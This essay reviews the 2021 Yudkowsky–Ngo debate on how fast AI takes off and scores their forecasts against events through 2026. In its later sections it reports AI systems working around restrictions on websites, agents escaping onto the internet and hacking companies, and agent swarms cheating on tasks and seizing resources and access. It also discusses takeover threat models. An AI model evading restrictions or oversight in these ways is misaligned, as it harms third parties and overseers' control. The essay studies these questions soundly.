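The term "shallow" is open to redefinition each time an AI does something new. Yudkowsky recognized part of this problem, saying that when a task turns out to need less thought than people supposed, AI will tend to do it earlier than they expected. To his credit, he also made predictions about scientific papers. He was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 would not produce reasonable papers that were actually correct. For a GPT-5 with the same design and more training, his answer was still "largely 'nope'". He could not absolutely rule out people somehow getting such papers from shallow systems within five years, but if they did, he would suspect that the shallow learning had added up to something deep.

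### Regulation as a barrier

Yudkowsky had another reason to expect little warning from the economy. He thought bureaucracy limited GDP more than technology did. Factories could already make homes cheaply, he said, but the established building industry had successfully lobbied for rules that stopped them. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and nearly all the remaining delay came from approval. AI that did these things better would change little unless it was also better at getting around the rules. He could even imagine AI shrinking the economy by 5%, if language models learned to file lawsuits and environmental objections automatically. Regulation would not stop an AI from releasing nanomachines that consume the biosphere, so the economy could stay on its usual course until that happened.

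Shah, commenting on 21 September, called this a fair point and moved somewhat towards expecting that companies would have deployed less AI by the time dangerous systems existed. Ngo was less convinced. He agreed that regulatory barriers were a huge problem, but they didn't seem to him "nearly severe enough to cause a fast takeoff", a sudden jump from modest AI to AI that dominates the world. He said he had no strong arguments for this yet.

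Yudkowsky's examples, housing and medicine, suit his argument because they are among the most heavily regulated industries. Companies can release most software without regulatory approval, and he expected them to make their money there. More importantly, his argument is about adoption, and a laboratory can study an AI that no regulator has approved. Even if Yudkowsky were entirely right about regulation, Ngo could still hope that people would learn alignment in time, though not that the world would become much richer. Ngo saw the distinction, and twice told Yudkowsky that he was asking what impressive things AI would be able to do, not what it would add to GDP.

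### Yudkowsky's forecasts

Yudkowsky was reluctant to name particular achievements. He said that in 2014 he had failed to predict that AI would master the board game Go within two years, even though he could have known everything about the rules. The forecasts he did make in 2021 varied a good deal in strength.

| Subject | Date | Forecast | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 14 September | AGI will kill everyone before they are on the market | "Expect", softened on 14 November to "would very tentatively guess" or "would not be the least bit surprised" |
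| AI companions | 14 September | Online anime companions will hold impressively humanlike conversations before the end | "Would not be surprised", offered as a science-fiction scenario |
| GDP | 14 September | It will stay on its previous trend until the world ends | "Expect" |
| Two identical strawberries | 14 September | The first AI able to make them will be one that could end the world | "I think" |
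| Riemann hypothesis | 25 September | AI may prove it before the world ends | "Pretty fine with" this |
| Turing test | 25 September | AI will pass restricted versions first, and the unrestricted test only after the world ends | Stated without qualification |
| Time remaining | 25 September | "Years, plural" at the current rate of progress | "Definitely", with a warning that such forecasts are unreliable |

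Yudkowsky based his forecast about cars partly on regulation. He thought that people able to build AGI could build a driverless car if they wanted to, but might not get it approved in time. Commercial robotaxis have since arrived before AGI. Ngo had also asked for the most impressive technology likely to reach the market, and was surprised when Yudkowsky named companions, because he expected something more advanced. Yudkowsky chose them because nobody would need a regulator's approval or a large corporation's help to release one.

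Yudkowsky's test for a "powerful AI" was whether it could design a biological system or a set of nanomachines that can make two strawberries, identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, and put them on a plate. To do this, the AI would have to invent a whole field of engineering in which fully detailed simulations take too much computation to run many of them. Ngo called this a reasonable bar. Yudkowsky allowed that a safer kind of AI might also be able to do it, but thought the dangerous kind would come first and end the world.

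Mathematics has no such obstacle, since a program can easily check a proof. Ngo's document predicted that narrow AI would become superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research. Yudkowsky replied that he had no trouble with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproved conjecture about prime numbers, but he objected to the idea of such an AI designing nanomachinery. He wrote that the two were "legitimately different orders of problem" and that only nanomachinery offered a way to end the danger from other AI projects. Ngo later predicted that mathematics, like Go, would turn out not to need deep thought, and Yudkowsky also had the sense that it was shallower than science. AI proofs of famous theorems therefore do little to show which of them was right, and what AI can do in experimental science and engineering is better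 evidence.

### Whether governments would prepare

A long intermediate period would help most if governments used it. Yudkowsky took the efforts of the United States and the Soviet Union to avoid nuclear war, which included a direct line between their leaders, as an upper limit on cooperation. He doubted that the two countries could set up such a line today if it didn't already exist. He guessed that governments would do as much about AGI in advance as they had done about mortgages before the crisis of 2007. He wasn't sure that this was more than 50% likely, but thought it far more likely than any other equally simple prediction. He put the chance above 50% that a given government, such as the American or the British, would prepare no better than it had for mortgage defaults before 2007 or pandemics before 2020.

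If governments did react, Yudkowsky expected them to be incompetent in some unpredictable way. His example was the US Food and Drug Administration, which stopped hospitals from using their own Covid tests early in the pandemic. Ngo said one could also conclude from the pandemic that governments will restrict a new technology at enormous cost to avoid even a small risk. He offered this to show that Yudkowsky was picking the pessimistic interpretation, not as his own main forecast. Yudkowsky answered that this lesson didn't fit the ban on hospital tests or the failure to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Ngo then asked what would have led anyone to predict the lockdowns, and Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't realized they were an option.

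Both men could find support in the pandemic, but one pandemic can't settle how governments will treat AI. Their forecasts also depended on what they expected of the intermediate period. Ngo asked whether the Cold War would still be the upper limit if the world made a century of progress in ten years, and Yudkowsky answered that he did not expect the world to come remotely close to that. In his September document, Ngo wrote that governments and society would probably put as much competent effort into AI risk as into fighting Covid, and might plausibly, though not probably, match the effort on climate change. He expected the case for action to grow stronger as researchers found compelling examples of AI misbehaving. Even so, he concluded that the measures he had in mind needed more effort than he had optimistically assumed, and he raised his estimate of the risk from AI.

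### Christiano's slow takeoff

With ten minutes left, Ngo asked Yudkowsky for his biggest disagreement with a February 2018 essay by Paul Christiano. The essay made the fullest case for the gradual transition that Ngo's hopes depended on. In his closing remarks, Ngo said that the argument now seemed to depend to a surprising extent on the speed of takeoff, and that a longer reply to Christiano would probably help a lot.

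Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval that ends before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has experienced. AI Impacts compares this definition with that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries and moderate if it lasts months or years.

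The essay *a slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates how abrupt Christiano's version could be. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year, while human output stays at 100 units. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that year began, AI produced only about 1 unit, so the total was about 101. Over those four years the total rose to 200, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make that a full doubling. The takeoff therefore barely counts as slow, although AI goes from about 1% of the economy to 75% in five years.

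Christiano argued that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. He suggested that the very powerful AI might produce growth of 50% a year, and that it would probably arrive years earlier. One reason is that investors would have an incentive to fund it first. If a certain sum could buy an AI able to take over the world, then someone six months earlier should have been glad to spend half as much on one that could transform it, and collect the profits in the meantime. In response to the example of chimpanzees, Christiano said that evolution did not select them for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make AI useful at every stage, so its usefulness should rise more steadily.

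Yudkowsky began a written reply within two hours of the end of the session. He accepted that a slightly weaker AI would come first, but not that it would have nearly as much effect. He expected self-improving AI to behave like a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every thousand neutrons produce 999 more, the reaction dies away, but if they produce 1,001, it grows about 22,000-fold over ten thousand generations. The two reactors are almost identical, and the first reactor to sustain a reaction had fallen just short of doing so an hour earlier. Yudkowsky also could think of no earlier company with 95% of the ideas behind Amazon and 10% of its value. He granted that developers' efforts to build general AI should make progress look at least somewhat different from evolution's. But he thought Christiano was treating smooth progress as the default without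 showing what kind of AI could double the economy and then stop short of anything more dangerous for four years.

His examples show that a small difference in design can make a large difference in results, but not that AI is near such a threshold or that developers would cross it before selling a great deal of useful AI. He also gave the answer less weight than Ngo did. He was willing to imagine language models persuading voters to open borders and allow more housing, which would double world output in four years before AGI arrived. He wrote that everyone would still die, because nothing in that story taught anyone to align an AGI. Ngo wanted the extra years because people might use them to learn how.

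## How AI progress since 2021 bears on each side

The table compares the main forecasts with events up to December 2026. It includes Paul Christiano because Ngo's hope for a gradual transition relied on Christiano's arguments.

| Forecast | Who made it, and how firmly | Outcome by December 2026 | Does it separate the views? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI kills everyone before driverless cars are on the market | Yudkowsky: "expect", later a very tentative guess | Wrong | Slightly, against Yudkowsky |
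| Anime companions hold humanlike conversations | Yudkowsky: would not be surprised | Happened | No |
| GDP stays on trend until the world ends | Yudkowsky: "expect" | Holding so far | Slightly, for Yudkowsky |
| AI wins Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | Yudkowsky: at least 16%. Christiano: 8% | Happened in July 2025 | Slightly, for Yudkowsky over Christiano |
| Transformative AI comes from a crowded, well-funded field | Christiano: his view depends on it | Holding so far | Yes, for Christiano |
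| GPT-4 can't write reasonable, correct papers, and probably nor can a GPT-5 of the same design | Yudkowsky: "pretty sure", then "largely 'nope'" | Right about GPT-4; later models prove new theorems | Somewhat, for Ngo |
| AI proves the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends | Yudkowsky: "pretty fine with" this. Ngo expected superhuman theorem-proving | Happened in November 2026 | No |
| The first AI able to make two identical strawberries could end the world | Yudkowsky: "I think" | Untested | Not yet |
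| A given government prepares no better than for past crises | Yudkowsky: over 50% | Unresolved | Not yet |
| Governments and society put as much competent effort into AI risk as into Covid | Ngo: likely | Not so far | Not yet |

### The forecasts that have come due

Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company was already selling a few such rides near Phoenix when Yudkowsky made his forecast, so he presumably meant a much bigger service, which Waymo now runs. The companions he mentioned have also arrived. Elon Musk's company xAI launched one, an anime character called Ani, in July 2025.

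His forecast about GDP has held up better. The world economy grew by a little over 3% in 2025, which is ordinary. Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) cites an estimate that AI investment made up 39% of US real growth in the first nine months of 2025, but that is money spent on building AI, and it is weak evidence of how much AI adds to output in the rest of the economy. Growth at this rate counts against the view that impressive AI would quickly make the world richer, but it doesn't refute Ngo, who had asked in 2021 what AI would be able to do.

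In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six Olympiad problems and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. When Christiano and Yudkowsky gave their odds in November 2021, both thought this result unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it at least twice the probability that Christiano did. On this evidence alone, someone who had trusted the two men equally should make a small shift and trust Yudkowsky's picture of AI progress about twice as much as Christiano's.

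Another part of the same conversation has turned out better for Christiano. Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that had learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, and suggested that this leap falsified Christiano's view that progress is smooth. Christiano answered that few people had been working on the problem. He guessed that earlier programs had improved about fourfold one year and twofold the next, so another fourfold gain wasn't very surprising. But he accepted that his view depended on transformative AI coming from a field where more work had been done than on language models by 2021, while Yudkowsky's view allowed it to come from a neglected field. The most capable systems since then have been language models, in the most heavily funded part of AI. Ngo's retrospective quotes a comparison showing that five technology companies now invest more than the whole world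 invests in producing oil and gas.

Yudkowsky was right that GPT-4 would not write correct scientific papers. By May 2026, however, a language model at OpenAI had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, so recent models aren't just GPT-3 with more training. Yudkowsky's prediction about a GPT-5 "with the same design" may therefore be technically correct. But he had also said that correct scientific papers within five years would make him suspect that shallow learning had added up to something deep, as Ngo expected it would.

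The two had also disagreed about this kind of training. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo thought it would be hard to build artificial environments rich enough for open-ended reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky replied that setting a hard problem usually takes much less effort than solving it, so environments would not hold AI back for long. He has been right about mathematics, because a person can state a theorem in a line and a program can check any proposed proof. Ngo was thinking more of long real-world projects with slow feedback, for which the question is still open.

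### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and announced the next day that it was valid. Alpöge says he guided the work to a promising analogy with a simpler problem, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

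Both Ngo and Yudkowsky had allowed for this, so the proof doesn't decide between them. Its timing is more informative. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the forecasting site Metaculus put the proof in the 2040s as recently as July and at 2035 just before the announcement, although many forecasters there rarely update their forecasts. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about 2050. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that it is very hard to tell in advance which problems can be solved at which level of ability, and that looks right.

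Other AI results preceded the proof, though. OpenAI's result on unit distances came six months earlier, its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem (about the flow of fluids) came in September, and a single release in October contained 706 more results. As Ngo had expected, AI visibly passed through the stages between school competitions and the hardest problem in the subject, but it did so in very little time.

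### What governments have done

Yudkowsky's forecast about governments is hard to judge before a crisis arrives. Britain set up an institute in 2023 to test advanced models, which is more than he implied by comparing governments' likely response to the mortgage crisis. In the United States, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counted three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI as of 4 December, none of which had become law. These measures fall far short of the Covid-scale effort that Ngo had thought likely. He also expected governments to take the danger more seriously once researchers had compelling examples of AI misbehaving. Researchers now have such examples, and there are bills that would let the American government block dangerous models. Ngo may have been right that governments would do more, but too hopeful about how much.

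### Whether this is Ngo's intermediate period

In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Josh Snider (2026) argues, in effect, that Ngo's intermediate period has begun. He points out that AI could do superhuman research before it could act broadly in the world by itself, although companies were training for both. He describes Claude as reliable enough to leave unsupervised on a computer for weeks, and thinks such a system might do for alignment research what it did for number theory. Snider takes the number theory proof as evidence against the usual objection that any AI able to help would already be too dangerous to trust, though he adds that people could still get things wrong.

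In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models tended to reuse old ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. So the best AI of 2026 can help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still do worse than a good research assistant. This roughly matches Ngo's prediction that AI would be superhuman at proving theorems well before it was fully general. It also counts somewhat against the view, which Soares attributed to Yudkowsky, that there would be no "half-capable" window.

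A commenter, Random Developer, was less reassured, arguing that if the only alignment that exists is weak and fails once a superintelligence has a strong reason to break it, a superhuman alignment researcher will have nothing to discover but could still help build its successors. Another commenter asked what Snider meant by autonomy, since AI already does research in the world. Snider's claim looks too strong after the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI got onto the internet and hacked into other companies.

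The length of the period also matters, and it is still uncertain. Yudkowsky had said that five years of AI dramatically raising world output would very pleasantly surprise him. Agents that could do hours of a programmer's work spread only in 2025, so even if the period began then, it is less than two years old. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) expects AI able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down, and gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. If this forecast is right, the period will not last five years. Others expect progress to take much longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that puts AI ahead of every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.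 Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

### The test of self-improvement

Most of this disagreement is about recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens after AI reaches human level, and the last five years have hardly tested it, because the test will come only once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Yudkowsky was right about the mechanism he defended in 2008 if each generation then arrives much sooner than the last, and wrong about it if research gets harder as fast as the AIs doing it improve, even if AI turns out to be dangerous for other reasons.

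The evidence from autumn 2026 is mixed. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. With thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, based its shorter forecast mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

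In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should generalize to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. But a proof checker gives a certain answer with little computation, whereas testing an idea about training can require a large, expensive experiment, and a gain in a small model may vanish in a large one. This could be why models that do superhuman mathematics did so badly on Epoch's task. Williams suggests more broadly that the skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Ngo doesn't expect a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself explosively without needing more chips.

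### Whether language models have utilities

Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, came close to testing Yudkowsky's forecast that a capable network would weigh outcomes roughly as expected utility theory describes. They asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, swapping the order of the options to cancel bias towards the one listed first. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers.

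Such utilities fitted larger models' preferences better. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, the kind that a money pump exploits. In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes were circular was under 1%, compared with 25% for answers chosen by coin flip. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models picked the outcome they had rated highest more than 60% of the time.

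This is the best evidence so far for Yudkowsky's forecast, which he made in advance, as Ngo had been asking him to do. But it concerns models' stated preferences. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing could give consistent answers because people mostly agree that, for instance, a cure for a disease is better than a small sum of money. Forcing a model to choose can also create a preference where there was none. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' answers to survey questions about values varied greatly with the format of the question. And a rate of 60% means that in many decisions a model did not pursue the outcome its stated preferences ranked highest.

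Hägele, Gema, Sleight and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at behaviour instead. They wanted to know whether capable models fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being erratic. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into bias, the part that is the same on every attempt, and variance, the part that changes. Their measure of incoherence is

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

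"The Hot Mess of AI" defines incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. If a model misses a target by 3 on average, with a variance of 1, its total error is 10 (the average miss squared, plus the variance) and its incoherence is 10%, so most of its error is consistent. If it misses by 1 on average, with a variance of 9, the total error is still 10 but the incoherence is 90%. On every task tested, failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The paper concludes that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a bad goal.

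This counts against the idea that more capable models automatically become more single-minded. But incoherence is only the share of the remaining error that comes from variance. If training cuts the first model's squared bias from 9 to 0.1 and its variance from 1 to 0.4, its incoherence rises from 10% to 80%, even though its total error falls from 10 to 0.5 and it hits the target far more reliably. Yudkowsky's argument is about systems that succeed at hard tasks, so a study of how they fail can't fully answer it. Neither paper shows whether a model keeps the same goals from task to task, which is the hardest part of his forecast to test.

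*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes actions Claude took on real websites that nobody intended. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. This resembles Yudkowsky's example of people who look for a way around a regulation, and presumably nobody set out to teach Claude to do this. The incidents give some support to his view that training an AI to get results also teaches it to get past obstacles. They don't show that Claude wanted anything beyond finishing its task, or that it would resist being corrected. Because Anthropic was looking for cases that had gone wrong, the report doesn't show how often Claude met a restriction and stopped.

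### How Yudkowsky reads these years

Yudkowsky has admitted that he underestimated how far language models would go. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2023, he recalled saying that adding more layers to such models would not lead all the way to AGI. He said GPT-4 had already gone further than he expected, and that one should say "oops" when this happens.

Yudkowsky also argued, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), that predicting human text can require more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists 3,233 followed by its prime factors, 53 and 61. Whoever wrote the page only had to multiply 53 by 61, but a model reading from left to right sees 3,233 first and has to factor it. This argument is quite different from calling GPT-3 a shallow memorizer. It resembles Ngo's argument in 2021 that predicting more patterns forces a network to understand more of the world, though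 Yudkowsky used his to warn that training on human text doesn't limit a model to human intelligence.

None of this has made Yudkowsky more hopeful. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes the escaped agents of that summer as swarms that worked together to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access. He had long expected capable AI to adopt intermediate aims of this sort, whatever its ultimate goal. After the Riemann proof, he compared Anthropic to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade but shows that the process works. He called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign. In 2021 he had told Ngo that a proof, unlike nanomachinery, offered no path to ending the danger from other AI projects. The two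 statements are compatible, because a result can be harmless in itself and still show that something dangerous is close. But the later one emphasizes what a proof shows about AI progress, which makes mathematics look less separate from the abilities he feared.

### How Ngo reads them

Ngo discussed the debate in March 2022 on AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022). He defined AGI by comparison with human general intelligence and admitted that this was imprecise, because people don't understand what general intelligence is. By 2026 he thought events had "vindicated" Christiano's case for a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky originally predicted. He also thought Christiano had been right that AGI might need no fundamental new insight into intelligence, since AI had come much closer to AGI without one.

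That is a fair comparison with Yudkowsky's view in 2008, when he expected RSI to drive far more of AI progress. But Christiano's own definition has not yet been met, because world output is growing at 3% a year, far too slowly to double in four years. If AI overtakes human experts as soon as the AI Futures Project expects, there may be no time for the four-year doubling.

Ngo has moved towards Yudkowsky's side on the value of abstract thinking about AI. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), he argues that alignment researchers' concepts turned out to describe language models better than those of mainstream machine learning. One example is situational awareness, a model's understanding of what it is and what situation it is in. Another is giving an AI an instruction in ordinary language, which made little sense in a field where a goal meant a programmed reward function. But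 he thinks that many current safety concepts, including "scheming" and "AGI timelines", are too vague to think with, which is close to his complaint about consequentialism in 2021.

Ngo is now excited about agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, as a way to align neural networks that companies would otherwise build without understanding them. In 2021 he told Yudkowsky he was "pretty uncertain" whether expected utility was a deep theory or a shallow one. When a sceptic commented on one of his 2026 posts that intelligence is probably too complicated for simple laws, Ngo appears to have replied that people could have said the same of physics before Newton, and of rationality before expected utility. That reply treats expected utility as an example of a good theory, which he wasn't prepared to do in 2021. It doesn't commit him to Yudkowsky's conclusion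 that trained AI will behave as the theory describes.

Christiano is still worried despite the slower takeoff. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he now gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He puts the chance of disaster at 50% if companies proceed as fast as they can, and he wants them to pause work on better algorithms until security and alignment catch up.

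In 2021, Ngo hoped that a gradual transition would give researchers time to learn how to align AI. In his retrospective, he argues that many of them spent the time making AI more capable. They developed the method of training models on human feedback that made ChatGPT pleasant to use, and ChatGPT then brought many billions of dollars into the AI race. They often justified this work by saying that it would make later progress slower and safer. Ngo doesn't claim to know whether the world is worse off for it, but he no longer thinks that "alignment research", as people now use the term, is reliably good.
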